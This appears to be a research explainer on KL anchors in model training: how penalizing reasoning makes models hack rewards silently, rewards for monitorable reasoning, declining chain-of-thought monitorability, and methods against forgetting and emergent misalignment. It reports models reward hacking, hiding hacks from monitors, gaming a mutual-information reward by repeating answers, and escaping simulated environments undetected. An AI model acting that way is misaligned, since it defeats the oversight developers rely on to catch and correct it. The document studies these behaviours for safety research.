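Olmo's unpenalized runs don't rule out memorization as part of the explanation. They show that memorizing a hack does not by itself remove the reasoning, but memorization could make the reasoning unnecessary, and the anchor could then remove it. Training with a different hack for each problem would test this. If the anchor still removed the reasoning, memorization could not be essential.

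### How the arithmetic example compares

The earlier arithmetic gives the best possible policy for each anchor. The reference model with 0.1% mentions is the closer match because these models had instructions not to hack and presumably rarely wrote about doing so.

| Training | Silent share of hacks in the example | Unfaithful share in UK AISI's runs |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Undetermined | Near 0% for Olmo, about 70% for Qwen |
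| Penalty on every token | 80% | About 100% for Qwen |
| Penalty on output tokens only | 0% | About 50% |
| Penalty on every token, and 0.5 points off for unfaithful reasoning | Near 0% | Near 0% |

*The example counts only hacks that the reasoning does not mention. UK AISI's measure also includes reasoning about a hack that does not follow. The last row of the example uses β = 0.02.*

Without a penalty, the objective doesn't determine whether a model discloses its hacks, which may be why Olmo and Qwen behaved so differently. If the penalty applies to every token, the prediction depends on how often the reference model hacked without mentioning it. The post doesn't give that rate, but a developer could estimate it by sampling the reference model many times and checking how many of its rare hacks went unmentioned.

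The output-token result fits least well. In the example, the penalty on silent hacks led to complete disclosure, but with a reward of 4 and β = 0.02, the pressure to disclose is slight. If the code subtracted the penalty from the reward, mentioning the hack would save only 0.11 points. If the code put the penalty in the loss, as GRPO does, there would be almost no pressure to mention the hack, because the model would hack nearly every time regardless. Removing the penalty from the reasoning therefore stops the suppression but creates little pressure to disclose. A larger β on the output tokens would test this explanation.

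The last row is easier to explain. At β = 0.02, a deduction of 0.5 multiplies the odds of disclosure by e²⁵, so even if the reference model very rarely disclosed hacks, the trained model would disclose almost all of them.

### Faithful hackers and wider misalignment

On tests of misaligned behaviour outside the coding tasks, models that disclosed their hacks showed misaligned behaviour about three times as often as models that hacked silently. This was true both of models trained without an anchor and of the model that kept the anchor and received the faithfulness reward, so the absence of an anchor cannot fully explain the difference. UK AISI suggests that a model that reasons explicitly about hacking learns something more general from it, while a model that hacks silently may learn only a narrow behaviour.

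If this holds, restoring faithfulness makes hacks easier to catch but may spread the harm if training keeps rewarding them. A developer who stops regularizing the reasoning would therefore do better to use the hacks disclosed there to find and fix the flawed tasks than to rely on a monitor after training.

The team calls the work preliminary. The hacks were easy and identical across problems, and the team hopes to see the experiment repeated with a larger model and more realistic tasks. Anthropic had reported the same hacks in its own production training environments. It is not publicly known whether frontier developers use KL penalties on reasoning. Frontier models may also start out more faithful, and developers may have removed the flaws that a model could exploit without written reasoning.

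Faithfulness can also be hard to measure. In the earlier experiments, the open GPT-OSS models learned to write two reasoning traces in a row and described the hack in only one. The team's simple keyword check covered both traces, but a check that covered only one could have classified the same attempt as not mentioning the hack.

Task difficulty may explain why other work suggests the opposite. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) finds that training on checkable rewards can make reasoning more monitorable, even when monitorability itself is not rewarded. The gains were negligible on excessively hard tasks and could shrink when training allowed longer reasoning. UK AISI selected problems that the models could almost never solve, so honest reasoning was hardly ever rewarded.

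### When training penalizes the reasoning directly

In October 2026, Google described a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run did not contribute to any production model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives it as an example of why Google avoids penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning. The figures are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

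During training, hacking-related words in the reasoning fell by 61%, while solution features associated with hacking rose by 26%. The share of hacks that were silent rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, silent hacks rose from 11 to 46 and disclosed hacks fell from 89 to 80. The drop in hacking-related words would then mostly reflect the model writing less about its hacks rather than hacking less.

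In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This comparison ties the fall in disclosure to the penalty, since reward hacking alone might also have changed the reasoning.

A penalty like Google's applies whenever the reasoning reveals a shortcut, even if the reference model would have written the same thing. The model can avoid it only by no longer revealing shortcuts or no longer taking them. An anchor instead penalizes distance from the reference model's text. It penalizes disclosure only when disclosure becomes more common than it was in the reference model, and it would penalize a fall in disclosure just as much.

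In the running example with the 5% reference and a full-path anchor, a deduction of 0.5 for mentioning a hack cut disclosure from 83% to 39% at β = 0.25. At β = 0.5, the same deduction would cut it only to 64%. A stronger anchor therefore offers some protection against an accidental penalty on the reasoning, if the reference model already disclosed its hacks.

UK AISI nevertheless regards both as optimizing the reasoning. It builds on a framework by Kaufmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in which two rewards conflict if the text that scores well on one cannot describe the computation needed for the other. A KL penalty on reasoning tokens acts as a hidden reward for sounding like the reference model, which conflicts with the task reward whenever the task rewards a hack. On-policy distillation and bonuses for varied wording may also act as hidden rewards, although UK AISI expects them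 to push behaviour in less specific directions. UK AISI argues that a company claiming not to optimize its models' reasoning should report any such terms.

OpenAI reported that it had accidentally exposed the reasoning of several models to graders during training, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear reduction in monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough grading pressure on reasoning would degrade monitorability, and it aims to avoid exposing reasoning to graders.

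Hiding the reasoning from the grader is also only a partial solution. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways in which training on outputs alone can change the reasoning. First, a model that learns to make its outputs look safe may generalize and make its reasoning look safe too. Second, because the output depends on the preceding text, safe-looking reasoning can earn reward indirectly by leading to safe-looking outputs. The paper's two countermeasures improve the trade-off between monitorability and task performance. An output-token anchor also affects the reasoning in the second way if the code subtracts the anchor's penalty from the reward.

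### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Anchors compare a model with its reference. Anwar and colleagues instead compare the reasoning with the output that follows it. They reward mutual information, which measures how much the reasoning z helps to predict the output y once the prompt x is known:

$$I(y;z\mid x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(y\mid z,x)}{p(y\mid x)}\right]$$

They prove that reading the reasoning can improve a monitor's accuracy only if this quantity is above zero. The extra accuracy is at most √(2I), where I is the information the reasoning carries about the property of interest, such as whether the patch hacks the tests.

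In the running example, the 5% reference has 0.14 nats of mutual information between mentioning a hack and hacking. A monitor that sees only the prompt does best by calling every attempt honest, and is right 94.6% of the time. Reading the reasoning raises its accuracy to 98.6%. The bound would allow an improvement of up to 53 percentage points, so it is little help in predicting how well a monitor will do in practice.

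Mutual information is also zero for a model that always hacks, whether it always mentions the hack or never does, because there are no honest attempts to tell apart from the hacks. It therefore doesn't measure honesty. It would also stay the same if "honest fix" and "hack" swapped meanings in the reasoning, although readers would be misled.

Computing p(y | x) exactly would mean averaging over every possible reasoning text, so the method uses the 16 attempts that GRPO already samples for each prompt. An output's score is the log of the ratio between its probability after its own reasoning and its average probability after each of the 16 reasoning texts. For example, if only one attempt's reasoning mentions the hack, the hack might have probability 0.9 after that reasoning and 0.01 after each of the other 15. The average is then 0.066, and the attempt scores ln(0.9/0.066) = 2.6 nats. If none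 of the 16 mentions the hack, the hack has the same probability after each of them and scores zero. The training code divides the score by the output's length, scales it and caps it before adding it to the task reward.

Anwar and colleagues tested the method on three tasks where a model can earn reward without doing the work:

- In a coding task, the model sees two unit tests and earns reward for passing them, while a third, hidden test reveals whether the solution is general. A light round of supervised training on examples of hacks ensured that the model would try them.
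- In a mathematics task, any negative number earns the same reward as the correct answer. The problems were hard, and the prompt hinted at the flaw.
- In a formalization task, the model translates a theorem into Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The reward checks only that the translation compiles, so an empty statement passes.

The task reward alone, with no monitor, made the reasoning less informative in mathematics and Lean. The model wrote plausible reasoning, often with correct intermediate steps, and then gave an output that exploited the flaw. GRPO normally includes a KL penalty. If these runs kept it, the suppression that UK AISI describes may have contributed to this loss of information.

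Some runs also rewarded the model when a monitor that read its reasoning judged it honest. This made the reasoning less truthful in all three tasks. In the coding task, hacking fell for about 400 steps and then returned, but by then the monitor no longer detected it.

Adding the mutual-information reward to that monitor reward kept the monitor accurate. The model unlearned hacking in the coding task and never started hacking in the mathematics task. In Lean, hacking fell substantially but did not disappear. In the coding and mathematics tasks, the monitor ended up about as accurate as it did under an alternative method whose reward used the true labels, which a developer would seldom have.

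The readability scores did not register any of this. A language model graded both legibility and coverage, which is how completely the reasoning explains the answer, from 0 to 4. Legibility was close to 4 throughout. Coverage varied:

| Reward | Coding | Mathematics | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, monitor and mutual information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

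Faithfulness needs to be tested separately from coverage. In coding and mathematics, the monitor reward raised coverage while the monitor's accuracy fell, so the reasoning became fuller but less truthful.

The mutual-information estimate is a more useful warning sign, and it needs no labels. In the runs with a monitor reward, it closely tracked the monitor's accuracy during training on coding and mathematics, with rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.87. The correlation in Lean was −0.10, so a developer would have to check that the estimate is informative for their task.

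### Whether a model can game the mutual-information reward

A model could raise its score by repeating its answer in the reasoning, which would make the output predictable without explaining how the model reached it. Anwar and colleagues found no such behaviour in the main experiments, but the small models may not have known that the reward existed. They therefore trained GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model, for 500 steps on graduate-level science questions. Some runs used prompts that described the reward:

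| Reward | Information in the prompt | Task accuracy | Mutual information | Reasoning with the answer at least twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | None | 91.4% | 0.039 | 0.6% |
| Task only | Full description of the estimate | 89.8% | 0.041 | 2.0% |
| Mutual information | None | 81.6% | 0.051 | 3.8% |
| Mutual information | Predictable answers score well | 91.3% | 0.064 | 55.1% |
| Mutual information | Full description of the estimate | 90.0% | 0.058 | 26.0% |

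A language model flagged at most 1.1% of attempts as deliberately exploiting the grading. Anwar and colleagues conclude that such exploitation is rare and makes no meaningful difference to the average score. They point out that repeating an answer earns nothing if the other attempts at the same question lead to the same answer, because every reasoning text then predicts that answer equally well.

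The table supports a more cautious reading, because when the prompt mentioned that predictable answers score well, more than half of the reasoning texts repeated the answer, and the gain in mutual information over task-only training roughly doubled, from 0.012 to 0.025. The judge rated few of these cases as deliberate, but a reward can favour repetition even if the model never writes about exploiting it. The damage to the reasoning was modest. Legibility stayed above 3.9 in every run, and coverage fell only from 3.81 to 3.52 in the run with the most repetition.

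The reward might also favour reasoning that predicts the output in a way only the model can interpret. Anwar and colleagues did not generally observe such private encodings, but accept that they are possible in theory. Anchoring the reasoning to the reference model would discourage these encodings, because the reference model would seldom write them. However, the anchor could also bring back the suppression UK AISI found.

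### Monitorability in late 2026

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) described readable reasoning as a useful but possibly fragile way to oversee models, and urged developers to consider how their decisions affect it. *Monitoring Monitorability* found frontier models generally, but not perfectly, monitorable. Monitors given the reasoning did better than those given only the actions, and longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor.

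Monitorability has declined since then. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, reports that the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a UK AISI report published on December 2, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the team expected.

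One of these properties is a model's limited control over what it writes in its reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the UK AISI study, says that recent models are better at leaving out specified content when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests used explicit instructions, so they don't measure how often models do this unprompted. The trend also isn't uniform across models, since, according to Cheng, the older Gemini 3.1 Pro still has more of this control than any current model.

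Watching actions instead of reasoning does not fully make up for the loss. In the least protected of UK AISI's simulated environments, 45% of the escapes that Claude Mythos 5.2 attempted succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions. Earlier models stayed below 15%. The tests used a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complex actions.

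Models are also becoming able to do more without written reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best model tested before it. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, trace this ability to better pretraining and some architectural changes, and expect OpenAI's models to become harder to monitor as they scale. The silent hacks in the UK AISI experiment depended on this ability, because an anchor could remove the written reasoning only where the model didn't need it. As models manage harder tasks without written reasoning, an anchor on that reasoning could remove the written signs of more elaborate hacks than the three in the experiment.

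## Testing for drift and lost capabilities

Training that makes a coding model better at fixing bugs can make it worse at tasks the reward never covered, such as translating text or reading charts. Developers can find these losses by scoring the model on tasks outside the training domain before and after training. For image models, the drift and diversity scores described earlier serve a similar purpose. Developers often report only the average change in scores, which can be close to zero even when the model has become much worse at one task.

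### The worst-k curve

Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CFA*, report the worst losses as well as the mean. They calculate the relative change on each benchmark, sort the changes from worst to best, and average the first k:

$$\Delta_b = \frac{s_b^{\text{after}}-s_b^{\text{before}}}{s_b^{\text{before}}}, \qquad \Delta_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Delta_{(i)}$$

Here s_b is the score on benchmark b, and Δ_(i) is the i-th worst change. The worst-k curve plots Δ_k for every k, so its last point is the ordinary average. With five invented scores for the coding model, it looks like this:

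| Task | Before | After | Change | Average of the k worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History questions | 70 | 42 | −40% | −40% (k = 1) |
| Following instructions | 80 | 76 | −5% | −22.5% (k = 2) |
| Translation | 60 | 63 | +5% | −13.3% (k = 3) |
| Science questions | 40 | 46 | +15% | −6.3% (k = 4) |
| Mathematics | 50 | 60 | +20% | −1% (k = 5) |

The average change is only −1%, even though the model has lost two fifths of its score on history. Real runs show the same pattern. Of the 68 runs that Kumar and colleagues compared, 20 had an average change better than −5% but lost more than 20% on their worst benchmark. In one run, the average rose by 2.0% while the worst score fell by 44.6%.

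The left end of the curve is sensitive to noise, because the lowest of ten noisy changes will usually be negative even if the model hasn't changed. For one chart-reading benchmark in the study, the standard deviation of the score was about a tenth of the score. Some of this noise cancels when both models answer the same questions. A developer can measure the rest by evaluating the unchanged model twice and plotting the worst-k curve of the score changes between the two evaluations.

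A model may keep its earlier capabilities simply because it learned nothing from the training. Kumar and colleagues therefore compare a method only if its gain on the training task is at least 80% of the median gain of the reinforcement learning baselines.

### Forgetting and distance from the base model

No developer can test every ability, so it would help to predict forgetting from the training task alone. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) reports a quantity that predicts it fairly well. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. For each task, they compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, which they ran with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. At equal performance on the new task, the models trained with GRPO kept much more of their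 earlier ability.

To find out why, the team used a small network that classified pictures of clothing and also judged whether handwritten digits were odd or even. They trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing. They then checked how well various measures of change predicted the loss:

| Change from the base model | Variation in forgetting explained (R²) |
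|---|---|
| KL divergence on the new task, averaged over the base model's outputs | 0.96 |
| KL divergence on the new task, averaged over the trained model's outputs | 0.93 |
| Weights, scaled by their estimated importance | 0.58 |
| Hidden activations (squared distance) | 0.55 |
| Weights (sum of absolute changes) | 0.34 |

Changes in the output distribution predicted forgetting much better than changes inside the network did. The best predictor was the swapped KL divergence described earlier, though it explained less of the variation in the language models, with an R² of 0.71.

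The digit task also shows why reinforcement learning changes the model less than supervised training does. For a picture of a 4, any even digit counts as correct. Suppose the base network answers with an even digit 60% of the time, and with 0 2% of the time. Reinforcement learning can reach full accuracy by dropping the odd answers and keeping the even ones in the same proportions, which gives a divergence of −ln 0.6 = 0.51 nats. Supervised training with 0 as the only label can also reach full accuracy, but with a divergence of −ln 0.02 = 3.91 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward ends at the correct policy closest to its starting point. The divergence in their proof averages over the trained model's outputs, so it isn't quite the same as the one that best predicts forgetting.

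A further experiment supports a causal link. The team calculated the labels that give full accuracy at the lowest possible divergence, and supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore depended more on the outputs the model learned to produce than on the training algorithm.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship. It estimated the same divergence from 100 examples per model, and the correlation with losses on other tasks was 0.52 (an R² of about 0.27), so a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues say that nobody yet knows why a shift on the new task disrupts old abilities, or whether the pattern holds for frontier models.

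### Collapses that a KL penalty did not prevent

Kumar and colleagues challenge the idea that reinforcement learning preserves a model's earlier abilities. They trained Qwen3-VL, which reads images and text, at sizes of 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each run covered one domain (navigation, medical questions or puzzles), and they then tested the models on ten other benchmarks.

In the worst GRPO run, the model reached 99.8% on the medical task while its score on CountBenchQA, a test of counting objects in pictures, fell by 67.4%. Its reasoning no longer matched the images. The model counted objects that were not there, took shortcuts and stopped checking its work. A legibility score would probably have missed these failures because the reasoning stayed fluent and well organized.

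The table gives each method's largest loss on any benchmark, across the combinations of domain and model size in which it learned the task well enough to compare:

| Training | Combinations compared | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3 of 9 | 100.0% |
| GSPO with a penalty on important weights | 8 of 9 | 94.1% |
| GRPO | 7 of 9 | 67.4% |
| CPO, which penalizes movement of the weights | 5 of 9 | 64.7% |
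| GSPO | 9 of 9 | 53.2% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 9 of 9 | 36.0% |
| Anchor on real examples | 9 of 9 | 20.2% |
| Anchor on random tokens (CFA) | 9 of 9 | 9.1% |

*GSPO is a variant of GRPO that works with the probabilities of whole responses.*

Of the existing methods, the KL penalty had the smallest worst-case loss, but it was still 36%. The penalty used prompts from the training domain and a β of at most 0.01. A stronger penalty might have protected more but slowed learning.

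These results don't necessarily contradict *RL's Razor*. Kumar and colleagues argue that earlier studies used tasks that pretraining had largely covered. Their own text-only models forgot little, losing at most 7.2%. *RL's Razor* also plotted a single score for all earlier abilities, which could hide a collapse in one of them.

### Anchoring on random tokens

CFA stands for Content-Free Anchoring. Kumar and colleagues draw tokens at random from the model's vocabulary to make 1,280 sequences of 2,048 tokens each, which read as gibberish. Before training, they run the reference model over these sequences once. At every position, they take the embedding (the vector that represents a token inside the model) of each possible next token, average them using the predicted probabilities, and store the result. The reference model can then leave memory. During training, the current model reads a small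 batch of the same sequences at each step and pays a penalty for predicting a different average:

$$L_{\text{anchor}} = \frac{\lambda}{BT}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_{i,t}\,\Big\|\sum_v \big[\pi(v\mid c_{i,t})-\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v\mid c_{i,t})\big]\,\phi(v)\Big\|^2$$

Here B is the number of sequences in the batch, T is their length, c is the random text up to position t, φ(v) is the scaled embedding of token v, and λ is the anchor strength.

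This penalty accounts for the meaning of tokens, whereas a KL divergence treats them as unrelated. Suppose the reference model predicts "big" with probability 0.8, and "large" and "small" with probability 0.1 each. Let their embeddings be (1, 0), (0.9, 0.1) and (−1, 0). Moving 0.4 of the probability from "big" to "large" gives a KL divergence of 0.53 nats, and so does moving it to "small". The squared distance between the average embeddings is 0.003 for "large" and 0.64 for "small". However, the penalty is zero for any shift that leaves the average embedding unchanged.

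The weight w is the variance of the reference model's log-probabilities at that position. It is close to zero when the model puts nearly all its probability on one token or spreads it evenly over all of them, and larger when a few tokens are plausible. The weighted penalty that Vassoyan and colleagues used for arithmetic does roughly the reverse, relaxing where the reference model is uncertain. But their penalty applied to the training task, where the model had to be free to make new choices. A strong penalty on random text restricts those choices less because random text isn't part of the task.

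For the 2-billion-parameter model trained on navigation, the results were:

| Training | Navigation accuracy | Largest loss on ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | – |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 75.7% | 33.2% |
| GSPO | 78.7% | 27.9% |
| Anchor on real examples | 85.7% | 14.1% |
| Anchor on random tokens | 87.0% | 3.5% |

Across all nine combinations, the largest loss with random tokens ranged from 0.1% to 9.1%. The same settings worked on other model families. With Gemma 4 E2B, for example, adding the anchor to GSPO reduced the largest loss from 48.0% to 3.6%. Adding the anchor made each training step about 11% slower than GSPO alone, while GRPO with a KL penalty was 37% slower.

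Real and random anchors use the same penalty, so comparing them better isolates the effect of the inputs than the comparison with GRPO's KL penalty, which also changes the training algorithm and the divergence. The real examples covered five kinds of ability. With about 0.6 million tokens, the largest loss was around 14% for both real examples and random tokens. With about 1.3 million, it was 13.3% for real examples and 8.6% for random tokens.

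Each kind of anchor had different weaknesses on further benchmarks. The model anchored on real examples lost 0.9% on text recognition, which those examples included, while the model anchored on random tokens lost 7.4%. On diagrams, which the real examples did not cover, the model anchored on them lost 6.5% and the model anchored on random tokens lost nothing.

### Collateral drift and interference

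A model with two weights, a and b, helps explain how gibberish can protect the ability to count objects. The training task depends only on a. Another skill depends slightly on a and strongly on b, and its drift is 0.1(Δa)² + (Δb)². Learning the task requires moving a by 1. Noisy gradients and details of the optimizer also move b by 0.6, which doesn't help with the task. The skill's drift is therefore 0.10 + 0.36 = 0.46.

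Kumar and colleagues call the 0.36 "collateral drift" because the task didn't require it. An anchor can remove it if the model's predictions on the anchor inputs depend on b, whatever those inputs are about. If the anchor's penalty is 0.5(Δb)², keeping that penalty below 0.01 keeps the skill's collateral drift below 0.02. The ratio of these two bounds, 2, is the transfer coefficient. In a full model, it is the largest ratio of the skill's sensitivity to the anchor's sensitivity across all directions in which training moves the weights.

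If the anchor inputs don't respond to b at all, the coefficient is infinite and the anchor gives no protection. Curated examples can respond strongly to the weights behind the skills they represent but not at all to others. Random tokens aren't chosen to represent particular skills, so they are safer when the developer doesn't know which ability is at risk.

The remaining 0.10 comes from interference, which occurs when the task and the skill need different values of the same weight. Random anchors can't remove it without reducing performance on the task. A developer who knows about the skill can add examples of it, which may lead training to a different solution. Kumar and colleagues deliberately produced interference by teaching a text model arithmetic in which the operators had different meanings. Its score on ordinary word problems fell from 25.5 to 13.8.

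The theory approximates drift with a quadratic formula that becomes less accurate as the weights move, although the training penalty doesn't use this approximation. The random sequences contain only text, so they never pass through the part of the model that processes images. According to the theory, they therefore can't protect that part if training changes it. In a small test network, random anchors lowered accuracy on the training task by 1 to 3 percentage points, because they also resisted some of the changes the task needed.

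CFA anchors step distributions, like the usual token-level KL penalty, but on text from outside the task. A coding model trained with this anchor could therefore change how it reasons about bug reports with little direct penalty. CFA would help a developer retain the model's other abilities more than it would help keep its reasoning readable or prevent it from hacking.

### Choosing the inputs for an output anchor

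Penalizing a model for moving away from a fixed reference on the training inputs can interfere with learning from those inputs. In *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe how the gradients of the task and the penalty conflict, which can slow training or make it unstable. They replace the fixed reference with a moving target. They first fine-tune a copy of the model in the ordinary way, then repeatedly train the original toward a mixture of its current predictions and the copy's. Ordinary fine-tuning on a mathematics task and a medical calculation task reduced performance on earlier abilities by more than 53%, while the moving target kept the reduction under 5%.

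However, their analysis implies that if every round fits its mixture exactly, the model ends up matching the copy's predictions on the training inputs. As with a refreshed reference, nothing then limits the total change on those inputs. The benefit must come from stopping before that point or from how the gradual route affects predictions on other inputs.

A more direct solution is to compute the KL penalty on different text. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) had the model write this text itself. They gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that begins a document, and it produced passages resembling its pretraining data. They then trained the model to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, with a KL penalty on those passages. The penalty almost eliminated the drop in performance on three tests of science and general knowledge.

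A KL penalty on another model's pretraining text worked equally well. But when Marek and colleagues instead trained the model to predict that text in the ordinary way, it forgot more than it did with no protection. This is probably because ordinary training makes the model learn the new text, while the KL penalty only penalizes changes to its existing predictions.

No choice of inputs helps if the model has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained a tiny model on so much English and Spanish text that it could not improve its Spanish without losing English. The anchor strength only determined how much English it lost in exchange for better Spanish. A larger model, or one with less pretraining for its size, could learn the new material with little loss. Low learning rates also reduced forgetting but required many more steps, whereas training on self-generated text allowed faster learning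 with little forgetting.

### Anchoring features, attention and concepts

Other methods protect earlier abilities by holding the network's internal state in place. LDIFS, which Mukhoti and colleagues proposed in 2024, penalizes the squared distance between the hidden vectors of the trained and original models:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\|h_\theta-h_{\text{ref}}\|^2$$

Here h joins the hidden vectors from selected layers at every token position. Hidden vectors can change without affecting the output, so this penalty may discourage harmless changes. It can also miss a small internal change that has a large effect on behaviour. *RL's Razor* reports a weak link between activations and forgetting, which is consistent with both problems.

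*Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough* (He and Hu, 2026) describes an attempt to preserve in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Attention weights determine how much a model draws on each earlier token, and in a model with this ability they should differ when the labels in the examples are wrong. Fine-tuning therefore rewarded Llama-2-7B for making this difference as large as possible. The difference rose from 0.516 to 1.413, just below its theoretical maximum, but correct examples still gave no advantage on the paper's question-answering test. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, fell from 37.1% to 27.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

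They also tried a true anchor, which penalizes the distance between the trained and original models' attention weights. Models with the anchor kept their MMLU accuracy, but so did models with no added term, which finished at 37.5%, so there was little forgetting for the anchor to prevent. The MMLU scores also come from only 240 questions, so each has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. He and Hu also used an anchor on the output logits as a baseline, and they don't claim the attention anchor is uniquely better than other anchors to the pretrained model.

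In *Confine to the Task, Anchor the Rest*, Kowsar, Medri and colleagues (2026) choose which internal features to protect with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes a hidden vector as a combination of a few concepts from a large dictionary. Using only the new task's data, they identify the concepts that most affect the task, then choose the most active of the remaining concepts to protect. One penalty discourages weight updates that point outside the directions of the task concepts. Another penalizes changes in how strongly the protected concepts respond.

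Restricting weight updates to the task direction can still alter a protected concept, because the directions of different concepts overlap. Suppose the task direction is (1, 0) and a protected concept's response is the dot product of the hidden vector with (0.6, 0.8). An update that adds (1, 0) to the hidden vector stays within the task direction but raises the response by 0.6. Also adding (0, −0.75) would cancel that change. A strict limit on the weights prevents this correction, while a soft penalty only discourages it. This may help explain why the strict version retained less than ordinary fine-tuning in the experiments, and why adding the concept anchor recovered only part of what was lost.

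Kowsar and colleagues tested the combined method on ten image-classification tasks and on instruction training for Llama-3.1-8B. With LoRA adapters, average retention on the image model rose from 74.1 to 80.2. The language model's score on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, rose from 27.6 to 43.5. These gains are relative to the same adapters without the penalties, so they don't establish that a concept anchor retains more than a KL penalty on well-chosen text. Protecting a few selected concepts worked better than protecting every feature. A concept anchor also lets a developer inspect the list of protected concepts, but it requires a suitable sparse autoencoder for the model.

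### Anchors against emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can damage a model's conduct as well as its skills. One example is emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow task. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when a model they had trained to write insecure code also began giving harmful answers to everyday questions.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared a KL penalty directly with LDIFS as a defence. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four sets of subtly harmful answers, covering code, law, medicine and security. The KL penalty compared the models' token predictions on the training data. LDIFS compared their hidden vectors at every fifth layer. Another language model then judged answers to general questions and to questions from the training domain.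 These are the averages over the four datasets:

| Training | Misaligned, general questions | Misaligned, training domain | Incoherent, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| Harmful answers, no defence | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| With LDIFS | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% |
| With a KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| With 5% selected safe examples | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

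*Each average combines single runs on the four datasets.*

The KL penalty prevented more than 90% of the broad misalignment, while LDIFS had almost no effect. LDIFS also left learning in the training domain unchanged, so at the strength used it hardly constrained the model. Kaczér and colleagues chose each method's strength after trying several, but did not set the strengths so that the model learned the same amount under both penalties. The result is therefore strong evidence against this LDIFS setting and weaker evidence against feature anchors in general. Both penalties added little compute to training.

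The KL penalty also blocked some legitimate learning. In one test, the model had to simplify expressions in which the arithmetic symbols had swapped meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the altered versions, and LDIFS did about as well, but with the KL penalty the model scored no more than 1%. On questions in Faroese, a language the model barely knew, the KL penalty did no harm, and accuracy rose slightly from 41.6% to 44.6%. Correct answers with the swapped symbols directly contradict what the reference model would write, whereas the Faroese answers mostly add to what it knows.

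The safe examples in the last row avoided this conflict because they came from outside the fine-tuning data. Kaczér and colleagues selected ordinary helpful conversations to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the original model did. Training on them prevented broad misalignment slightly better than the KL penalty did and didn't impair learning in the training domain, although more of the model's answers were incoherent. The researchers didn't test a KL penalty on those same conversations, which would have separated the effect of the inputs from that of the penalty.

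All of these anchors are useful only if the reference model is worth preserving. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct already gave misaligned answers to about 3% of the coding questions, and a stronger anchor would pull the trained model toward that rate rather than toward zero. If the reference model already hacks without saying so, an anchor can preserve that habit too. Developers should therefore run the tests for hacking, faithfulness and misalignment on the reference model before anchoring to it.
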